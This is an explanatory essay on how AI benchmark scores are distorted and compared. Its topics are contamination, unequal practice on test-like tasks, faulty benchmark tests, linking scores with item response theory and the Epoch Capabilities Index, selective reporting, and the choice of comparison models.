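Two models can take the same test under identical conditions and still differ in how well their developers prepared them for it. The most serious form of preparation is contamination, where the model's training data includes the benchmark's own items, perhaps with the answers. This often happens by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, which includes many benchmarks. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test, or tune the finished product to a test they know, as Meta did when it customised a version of Llama 4 Maverick for Arena's voters.

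Contamination makes a score false, because readers take the score as an estimate of how the model will do on new tasks, and an answer recalled from training is no evidence of that. Practice on similar tasks gives the model a real skill, so it should score about as well on new questions of the same kind. But the score is narrow, because the skill may not extend to the wider ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Tuning also makes a score narrow, and the score becomes false if people apply it to a version without the tuning, as happened with Maverick. Baack and colleagues likewise treat optimising for a known testing method as less severe than training on the test's contents.

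Even equal contamination distorts a comparison between two models, because the weaker one gains more from it. Suppose a model has seen a fraction c of a benchmark's items. If it gets a fraction m of those items right, and would have got a fraction a of them right without having seen them, contamination raises its score by c × (m − a). If two models have both memorised 10% of a benchmark, one that would have scored 70% gets 73%, and one that would have scored 30% gets 37%.

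Outsiders can rarely find out how much of a test a model saw in training. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that nobody can measure it directly without access to the training data. Developers can search their own data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This search can find benchmark items copied into the new tasks, but not those in the data the underlying model was trained on earlier.

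A developer can also prepare a model thoroughly for a test without copying anything from it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, keeps only the top-scoring tenth of the text for training.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argued that training on tasks similar to those in a test distorts comparisons between models, even when every developer has behaved properly. Most developers keep their training data secret, so they could not measure how much of this training each model had received. They gave every model the same additional training on such tasks and tested it again.

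They used 56 base models, which have had general training on large amounts of text but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to describe practices that may prepare models for tests. Qwen's developers mixed instructions and answers into the general training text, for example, and Meta used benchmark results to choose the mixture for Llama 3. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore divided the models at November 2023 and fitted this equation:

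accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, c₀ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The practice material for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems.

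| Lead being measured | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models over older ones, after the same practice | under 1 | under 1 |
| Older models given practice over the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups, after further practice for both | under 1 | under 1 |

The third row shows that practice alone can create a lead about as large as the one that newer models had.

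Contamination is a less likely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually check which answer a model gives the highest probability, without showing it the options. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, removing the options eliminated their lead. If the newer models had memorised the answers, we would expect them to lead in both formats. They seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more about the subjects.

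The same practice also changed how the model families ranked. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal computation, and every Pythia model did no better than guessing. Afterward, none of the three families was clearly ahead.

Newer models can still be a good choice. Llama 3 8B took about as much computation to train as Llama 2 70B and nearly matches its scores, but it is much smaller, so it is cheaper to run. The explanation depends on the assumption that enough practice brings every model to the same level of preparation. The older models did catch up, which is some evidence for this.

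The extra practice may also hide real differences in ability. If one model can already solve school mathematics problems and another needs 600,000 examples to match it, a customer who wants to use a model today should prefer the first. A company that plans to train the model on its own data anyway has less reason to. Scores before and after practice measure different things, and which score matters depends on what the reader plans to do with the model.

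### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this adjustment into a general testing method. They trained 61 models with public weights separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using training questions kept apart from the test questions. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that the benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

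Model rankings also became more similar across benchmarks in the same subject. Between the mathematics benchmarks MathQA and GSM8K, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. So some of the ranking changes between subjects in the BenchHub experiments may reflect unequal practice, although the models would probably still differ in their strengths if they had practiced equally.

Identical training could create agreement by making the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted ordinary text from 2025 before it received any extra training. These rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average tau of 0.78, so much of the order seems to have existed before the training. For models that had been trained as assistants, the figure was only 0.51. The choice of benchmarks may also have made the method look better than it is, because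 the researchers excluded six on which training gave odd results, for example because more than 20% of the models did not improve.

Most readers of a launch table cannot use this method. It needs suitable training questions, which many benchmarks no longer provide, and some commercial developers make it hard for outsiders to train their models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the effect among today's leading models is unknown.

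The result can also depend on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset.

One proposed method is to let a model practise on the benchmark's own questions, with the answer to only one example. The model first learns from that example, then answers each of the other questions repeatedly, and the training rewards its most common answer to each. Models that practised on half of the questions did almost as well on the other half, so they had not just memorised the questions, even though the method resembles contamination.

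Wang and Heckel applied this method to a Qwen mathematics model and to versions of it that other teams had trained to reason. In published results, those versions led the original by about 27 points on average, but the lead nearly disappeared once all the models had the same practice. Some of the 27 points may come from differences in testing conditions, because the published scores came from different papers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's output, stayed ahead of the original even after the same practice.

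### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems it published in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons. The problems come from fixes that programmers made to public software projects, and many AI developers train their models on code from such projects.

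To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for 15 turns. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem's text for some problems. Gemini reproduced both for one problem when it was given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that its questions had not revealed too much.

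This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. But OpenAI doesn't say how many they had seen or how many points this added to their scores, so readers cannot use the audit to correct a score or to work out which developer benefited most.

In a separate review, experienced software engineers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of 138 problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and others checked for features that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI had chosen these 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct work cause failures, so they should be less common among the other 362 problems, and the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The review found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

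Faulty tests can also increase the advantage a model gains from contamination. Suppose two equally good models solve 380 of the 418 problems with no known fault. One has also memorized enough of the original repairs to pass 20 of the faulty problems, so it scores 80% and the other scores 76%. Similar memorization may have helped GPT-5.2 solve 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One test required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem did not mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled that a later release of the software had introduced it.

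OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best reported pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3%, so if 30% of them are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, but memorized solutions or lucky guesses could also have helped.

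### What new and held-out questions can show

A model cannot have memorised questions written after its training ended. Held-out benchmarks are also meant to prevent memorisation, by keeping their questions from developers and the public. A model that does well on new or held-out questions probably isn't relying on remembered answers. Its score may still reflect more practice than other models had, because training on thousands of old multiple-choice questions also helps a model answer new ones.

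Questions do not stay new for long. Baack and colleagues note that papers at major AI conferences usually appear five to six months after the submission deadline, which leaves time for contamination before a benchmark comes into wide use. Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly, but then testers have to rerun older models to compare them with new ones. Held-out questions can also leak, because a tester who runs a closed model through its developer's service sends the questions to that company.

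New benchmarks may also differ from old ones in difficulty. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, so a lower score on it does not measure contamination. Others, like AIME, have very few questions.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could examine SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests are public. As Bansal and Maini point out, open benchmarks allow others to reproduce and improve the results. With private questions, readers have to trust the curator, as they do with the US government's held-out tests of Chinese models.

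The curator may have a stake in the outcome. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also runs private leaderboards that rank their models. Bansal and Maini found that its customers included OpenAI and Cohere. They worry that a company in this position could favour a client's strengths when it designs a test, or use similar questions for training and testing. Even if everyone involved is honest, the experts who write a client's training answers might later prefer models that answer as they do.

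To illustrate this last risk, Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time. The two judges disagree, but the experiment cannot establish which of them is biased, since the copy trained on Claude's answers may be better. The experiment also uses AI models in place of human experts, and Bansal and Maini say they do not see this effect in Scale AI's current rankings. They recommend that curators disclose their financial ties and separate the people who produce training data from those who run the tests.

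### When one model drops further than another

Suppose model A falls from 90% on an old benchmark to 80% on a new one, while model B falls from 85% to 82%. A's drop is 7 points larger, and it is tempting to put this down to preparation for the old test. Let P be the points a model gained on the old test from preparation that doesn't help with the new one, and let D be the points it loses because the new test is harder for it. Each model's drop is P + D, so:

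7 = [P(A) − P(B)] + [D(A) − D(B)]

The extra 7 points can be attributed to preparation only if the second bracket is zero, meaning the new test is harder by the same amount for both models. If the new test contains more geometry and A is weak at geometry, that could account for all 7 points. Even when the bracket is zero, the 7 points are only the difference between what A and B gained from preparation. A might have gained 10 points and B 3, or A 15 and B 8 if the new test is easier.

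A tester can check whether the two benchmarks differ in difficulty by running both on other models that finished training before the old one came out. If those models all drop by about 3 points, A's drop of 10 looks suspicious. The check works best with models about as capable as A, because the same change in difficulty can change percentage scores by different amounts for stronger and weaker models. For example, B's odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of about 1.24. The same change in odds would have taken A from 90% to 87.9%, so by this measure A's unexplained drop is 7.9 points.

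The tester must also use the same version of each model, with the same harness, effort and scoring, on both tests. Neither model can have been specially prepared for the new test. If B's developer bought training data from the new test's curator, B's small drop may be a result of that preparation.

Chance could also explain the difference. With 200 questions in each test and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. If the new test has only 30 questions, the standard error rises to about 7.5 points.

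If the tester picked A because it had the highest old score among several models, part of its drop may also be due to good luck that raised the old score and didn't repeat. The same can happen when a developer reruns its best version.

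## Can incomplete scores from many sources be put on one scale?

Two models' published scores often come from different tests, and averaging whatever scores exist rewards the model that took the easier ones. In this invented example, models A and B share no test, and model C has taken both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | none | 80% |
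| B | none | 50% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 24% | 47% |

B may well be the best of the three, even though A has the highest average by far, because B beat C by 26 points and A beat C by only 10.

Item response theory quantifies this intuition by estimating the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together, on one scale. It comes from educational testing, where students often take different tests. The US government's index of American and Chinese models also uses it.

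### From percentages to abilities

In the simplest version, the probability p of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the answers right. Solving for ability gives:

ability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p))

The last term is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose the easy test has difficulty 0 and the hard one has difficulty 2. A's 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so its ability is 0 + ln 4 = 1.39. B's 50% means even odds, so its ability is 2 + ln 1 = 2. B is therefore 0.61 ahead of A on the common scale, even though its raw score is 30 points lower. The same formula predicts that B would get 88% on the easy test and A would get 35% on the hard one, which fills in the missing scores.

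We estimate the tests' difficulties from models that took both. C's log-odds are 0.85 on the easy test and −1.15 on the hard one. C is the same model both times, so the hard test must be harder by 2.0. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so only differences matter, and we could set the easy test's difficulty to 0.

The order of A and B therefore depends on a third model. If C had scored 40% on the hard test, the gap in difficulty would be 1.25, B's ability would be 1.25, and A would be ahead. With 200 independent questions in each test, B's lead of 0.61 has a standard error of 0.32, so its 95% interval just includes zero. More models that took both tests would make the link more precise. If no model or chain of models connects two tests, the scores contain no information about which test is harder.

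Fuller versions of the theory describe each question with more numbers. A textbook by the Stanford AIMS Lab uses three: difficulty, discrimination (how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models) and the chance of guessing correctly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a variant of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the variant in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and Google's models are among those the index ranks, but Epoch AI's *Overview* calls the index an independent product over which Epoch has full rights.

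Results for single questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, so the index uses whole-benchmark scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope plays the part of discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index, with different slopes:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
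| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A lead of 10 percentage points near the middle of the range therefore corresponds to about 5 index points on WeirdML, but only about 2 on ARC-AGI. Near 0% or 100% both curves are flat, so models of quite different capability get almost the same score. This flatness is also a problem for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which hardly any model does well yet. The Rosetta Stone paper says its method probably overestimates their difficulty.

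The original paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14 it uses developers' own reports, and most of these are older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. The positions of recent models probably depend mainly on Epoch's own runs and the outside leaderboards.

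Before fitting the curves, Epoch subtracts the benefit of guessing from each score, so 62.5% on a test with four options per question counts as 50%. It also takes each model's highest score across reasoning efforts and hosting companies, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Like publishing the best of several runs, this slightly favours models that testers have tried in many settings. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

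The paper used least squares to find a single best value for each model. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values, and publishes the mean with a 90% interval. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two have no interval. It puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). If the errors in these two scores were independent, there would be about a 61% chance that Fable's true score is higher. Both scores depend on the same estimated difficulties, so their errors are partly shared and the actual probability could be somewhat different. With this much uncertainty, it is reasonable to treat the two models as tied.

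Some evidence suggests that the scale measures more than success on its own benchmarks. In the Rosetta Stone paper, a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index's inputs, so they can't serve as an independent check on the current version.

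### Adding more benchmarks

An index builder can pick a few good benchmarks or use every score available. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) used 5,371 self-reported scores to test which works better. The scores cover 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, so only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score.

They fitted a curve to each benchmark, much as Epoch does, first with ten well-known benchmarks and then with all the benchmarks. Each time, they hid whole families of related benchmarks and compared the fitted ranking of models with the ranking on the hidden ones. Using the full set raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839, a gain of 0.035 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.052). Both fits used the same models, so the gain did not come from adding or dropping models.

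The case for linking over simpler methods is weaker. One alternative is to express each score as a distance above or below the benchmark's average and then take the mean. With the ten selected benchmarks, this did slightly better than linking, at 0.819. With all the benchmarks, it scored 0.827, slightly below linking, but the difference could be chance. Linking had a larger advantage among models with fewer scores (0.80 against 0.77), but this was also not significant after Lin and Lin corrected for the number of comparisons. Adjusting for the difficulty of each test seems to matter much more than the exact shape of the curve.

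Two sensible indices can disagree about particular models. Lin and Lin also applied their method to scores from Artificial Analysis and compared the result with that company's own index. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 across 603 configurations, but Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort ranked sixth in one and seventeenth in the other.

### Benchmarks that repeat each other

Using every available score creates a new problem, because similar benchmarks count several times. The Rosetta Stone paper points out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight, although the data are the same. Benchmarks also overlap in practice. MMStar, a test of questions about images, takes 345 of its 1,500 questions from MathVista, another such test. A public leaderboard averages the scores on both.

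Lin and Lin reduce the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two lists measures how different the descriptions are. The weight of benchmark i is then:

weight of i = 1 / Σ exp(−d² / 2h²)

The sum runs over all the benchmarks, including i itself, and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. A benchmark with no near neighbours has a weight of about 1. Five identical listings each have a weight of 1/5, so together they count as one benchmark.

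To test this, Lin and Lin took eight benchmarks one at a time, added four exact copies of each to the collection, and refitted the ranking. An ideal method would leave every model's rank unchanged. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new weights, though some still moved by up to 44 places.

The new weights can do worse than equal ones when models report different tests. In another trial, only a quarter of the models that had reported the original benchmark also reported the copies. The average movement was 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal ones. The benchmark gets its full weight of 1 for a model that reports all five listings, but only 1/5 for a model that reports just the original, so that result counts for too little. Such low overlap is common in the real collection. For 66 of the 148 benchmarks, at most a quarter of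 the models that reported the benchmark also reported its nearest neighbour.

Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it reports, reduced the movement in this trial to 0.15 places. Lin and Lin designed this version after seeing the problem, so it still needs a test on fresh data. Neither version predicted hidden benchmarks clearly better than equal weights did. With the weighting, adding copies changes a ranking less, but there is little sign that the ranking is more accurate.

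It can also discard useful information. RULER tests how well models handle long texts at six different lengths, and one small model's score falls from 91.2% at the shortest length to 61.4% at the second longest. The descriptions of the six tests are so alike that the method gives them a combined weight of about 2.6 instead of 6. Whether that weight is right depends on how much the reader cares about long texts.

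### One ability or several?

Linking assumes that one main ability explains a model's scores, that each test's results come from comparable conditions, and that scores are not missing because they were bad. If any assumption fails, the ranking can be wrong even with a very large number of scores.

Suppose A has an ability of 3 in programming and 1 in understanding images, and B has the opposite. A reader who cares equally about both skills should rate both at 2. If A has taken only programming tests and B an even mixture, the index puts A at 3 and B at about 2. The index then predicts that A will score 73% and B 50% on a programming test of difficulty 2. The prediction for A is correct, but A would score only 27% on an image test of the same difficulty.

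Real models have uneven skills of this kind. In the Rosetta Stone data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper cites Greg Burnham's analysis of almost the same data, which found that explaining most of the variation required a second factor, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness". Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low index value despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

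An index can estimate several abilities at once, but this takes far more data. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rebuilt Epoch's index with four abilities and included human test-takers. Most people do nearly perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can fit both. The index predicted hidden scores much better with four abilities than with one, although some of that improvement surely comes from including people.

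The average test-taker had only about six scores, and 6% of the cells were filled. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities until the team assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption is reasonable for forecasting but awkward for comparing models, because the rating of a new model with few scores then depends partly on its predecessor's.

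### When conditions differ within a test

The index counts differences in testing conditions as differences in capability. If a better harness raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, the capability implied by that score rises by about 2 index points on ARC-AGI, or 5 on WeirdML. The model's other scores dilute the effect, but less so if it has close to the minimum of four scores.

Linking also spreads the error to models that were tested correctly. In the example at the start of this section, suppose C had a better harness on the hard test and scored 40% instead of 24%. The hard test would then look easier than it is, and A would overtake B, even though both of their scores are correct. An error in one model's result can be harmless when many models connect the tests. But if most of the connecting models had the better harness, adding more of them would make the estimate more precise without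 removing the error.

Epoch AI uses consistent settings for the benchmarks it runs itself. For outside results, the Rosetta Stone paper notes that models on the same benchmark were generally evaluated with different harnesses. Epoch AI relies on the creators of those benchmarks to verify submitted results, and it knows less about how they were obtained.

Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks whose versions or settings were unclear, such as LiveCodeBench results from unspecified date ranges. On the same models and the same hidden benchmarks, this raised the correlation from 0.743 to 0.791 for the ten-benchmark selection, or what remained of it, and from 0.794 to 0.815 for the full collection. The removal helped the small selection nearly as much as adding all the other benchmarks did. It also halved the full collection's advantage to 0.024, which was no longer significant after correction. Because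 the removal also changed the mixture of subjects, more consistent conditions may not explain the whole improvement.

### Scores missing because they were bad

Developers leave out tests for many reasons, such as cost, and most of these don't distort a linked ranking. Even a developer that avoids all hard tests gains no advantage in principle, because the method adjusts for how hard each test is. But a developer does distort the ranking if it withholds results that are worse than its model's ability would predict.

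Suppose a model of ability 2.0 takes four tests of difficulty 2. It should score 50% on each, but because of chance and uneven skills it gets 65%, 55%, 45% and 35%. The method correctly estimates its ability at 2.0 from all four scores. If the developer publishes only the best two, the estimate is 2.4. A rival with an ability of 2.2 and all its results published would then rank below it.

Selective reporting can also lower the rival's rating directly, by distorting the estimated difficulty of tests. Suppose a group of models has an ability of 2.0, correctly estimated from other tests. On a new test of difficulty 2.0, their published scores average 60% because their developers published only results that beat expectations. The method therefore estimates the test's difficulty as 1.6. An equally able model whose tester publishes an ordinary score of 50% then gets a rating of 1.6 from this test.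 It looks worse than the others only because its tester published a score that their developers would have withheld.

Epoch acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, so it adds its own test results and those of independent leaderboards, which appear whatever the outcome. This protects well against cherry-picking if the testers choose models and tests without regard to the likely result. It protects less well when a leaderboard relies on developers to submit their models, since a developer can withhold one that did badly in private tests.

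Lin and Lin deleted three quarters of the scores from a nearly complete table of 30 models on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. When they chose which scores to keep at random, the fitted ranking had a correlation of 0.174 with hidden tasks. The correlation fell to 0.112 when they strongly favoured keeping high scores and to 0.074 when they strongly favoured keeping low ones. Weighting the benchmarks equally gave similar drops. Even 0.174 is low, so the ranking predicted little to begin with, and the deletion rules were artificial. But deleting scores according to their value clearly lowered the correlation more than deleting the same number at random.

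Lin and Lin could run this experiment because they knew the deleted scores, but the missing scores in their main collection are unknown. The rank correlations of about 0.84 cannot show whether developers withheld bad results, because the scores hidden in that test were published scores, which had already passed through any selection.

Suppose a model with a true ability of 2.0 takes 20 tests. Ability estimates from single tests average 2.4 for its best ten results and 1.6 for its worst ten, and the developer publishes only the best ten. A researcher hides one published result, estimates the model's ability from the other nine at about 2.4, and finds that on average the hidden result fits. The method passes this check, but its predictions for the ten unpublished results would be too high by an average of 0.8 on the ability scale. If every developer selects results to the same extent, the ranking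 of models may still be roughly right. If some select more than others, the ranking favours them, and predictions of published scores will still look accurate.

A better test would use results that the developer did not publish. Lin and Lin found that Artificial Analysis had run 13 of the 148 benchmarks itself, often on models whose developers had reported no score. They added these scores to the collection but still checked the ranking against self-reported ones. A researcher could instead fit the ranking to the self-reported scores, then predict the Artificial Analysis results separately for tests the developer had reported and tests it had left out. Differences in harness should affect both groups about equally. If developers withheld bad results, the predictions would overestimate scores more on the tests they left out.

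## How does the choice of comparison models shape the verdict?

A complete set of scores on one scale still doesn't show whether a model is good. That also depends on its comparators, the models that someone chooses to measure it against. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI published its scores on eight benchmarks next to those of six other models. Kimi compares with four of them as follows:

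| Comparator | Tests on which Kimi scores higher | Kimi's average lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, a leading closed US model | 1 of 8 | −8.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4, an older closed US model | 3 of 8 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model | 7 of 8, with one tie | +4.3 |
| gpt-oss, a US open-weight model | 7 of 8 | +7.1 |

Kimi's own scores are the same in every row, but depending on the rival chosen, a writer could truthfully describe the model as far behind, level or far ahead. CAISI's summary compared Kimi with several models, calling it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release and a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but still behind leading US models.

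### Which comparator suits which question

| Comparator | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The newest and strongest rival | How far is this model from the best available today? |
| An older model | How long ago did someone else reach this level? |
| A rival at the same price | Which model gives a buyer more for the money? |
| A rival of the same size | Which model should someone with limited hardware run? |
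| The best open-weight model | What is the best option for someone who must keep data in-house? |
| A rival at its strongest setting | What is the most the rival can do? |
| A rival at its default setting | What does an ordinary user get? |

Stoltz and colleagues observe that researchers typically cherry-pick competitors unless a field has one obvious champion. Readers will usually take a launch table that leaves out the strongest rival as an answer to the first question in this list, even though it may answer one of the others.

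Which rival model is strongest also changes quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026. By mid-September it ranked ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, so a comparison table that was accurate in July could mislead a buyer in September.

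Size matters in these comparisons because an open model can be too large for most people to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points, the best open model that fits on one server trailed by 10, and the best that fits on one graphics processor trailed by 23. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 processors. For a hospital that wants to keep its data on a single server, the relevant gap is 10 points.

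A closed model can have a version that customers cannot buy. In July 2026, CAISI tested the capabilities of several US models without their system-level safeguards, the outer filters that block some requests, to measure the most the models can do. This is a sensible choice for judging what a country's developers can build, but a customer would get the filtered version, which might refuse some of the same tasks.

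### Copied scores and weak baselines

Developers also need scores for the rivals they choose. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined how they got them in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 that a popular software library links to. In 8 reports, the developers reran the rival models under one setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Eight reports included at least one test by a third party. These groups can overlap. For example, Mistral AI reran every rival model for its Mistral 7B report and also mentioned an independent human evaluation.

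These counts are uncertain. Two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that each supporting quotation appeared in the report. No human has checked the coding, though the first two models agreed well on these three questions. The reports date from 2020 to 2026, so the counts don't describe current practice specifically, and none of the reports covers a closed model. If the 40 reports are representative of open-weight reports in general, the share that reran the comparison models could be from about 10% to 35%.

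Rerunning a rival model removes many differences in testing conditions, but the tester may set the rival up badly. In a 2025 re-examination of seven reasoning papers, which Stoltz and colleagues cite, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the papers reported baseline scores that were too low. The papers tested reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and compared each trained model with the same model before that training. In quite a few cases, the starting model, when tested properly, did better than the trained model.

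The arithmetic is simple:

reported gain = real gain + points missing from the baseline

Suppose a starting model scores 50% in the researchers' test but would score 70% with suitable settings. If the trained model scores 68%, the paper reports an 18-point gain, although the model has become 2 points worse.

Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary causes, such as an unsuitable temperature, a tight limit on answer length, or software that fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. Training may then raise the score mainly by teaching the model the expected format, which a better prompt could do without any training. One of the seven papers reported that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's score by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. That gain is less puzzling if much of it comes from adapting to the test's format.

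Chandak and colleagues compared published scores rather than rerunning the models. Some of the official Qwen figures came from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models may have answered without any. They concede that this is not fully fair, but argue that a model with better reasoning should at least beat what adding examples to the prompt achieves without further training. That is a reasonable standard for judging whether the training was worthwhile, but the missing points in the baseline are partly due to a difference in testing conditions.

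The problem also occurs outside language models. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers underreported how well the standard methods perform.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading US models, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. According to CAISI, the results in DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro on a level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

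The two verdicts don't seem to come from different scores on the same tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions, to check that it was running the model correctly. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to use. CAISI's table for nine benchmarks gives these percentages:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 by |
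|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 79 | 63 | none | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 5 |
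| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 0 |

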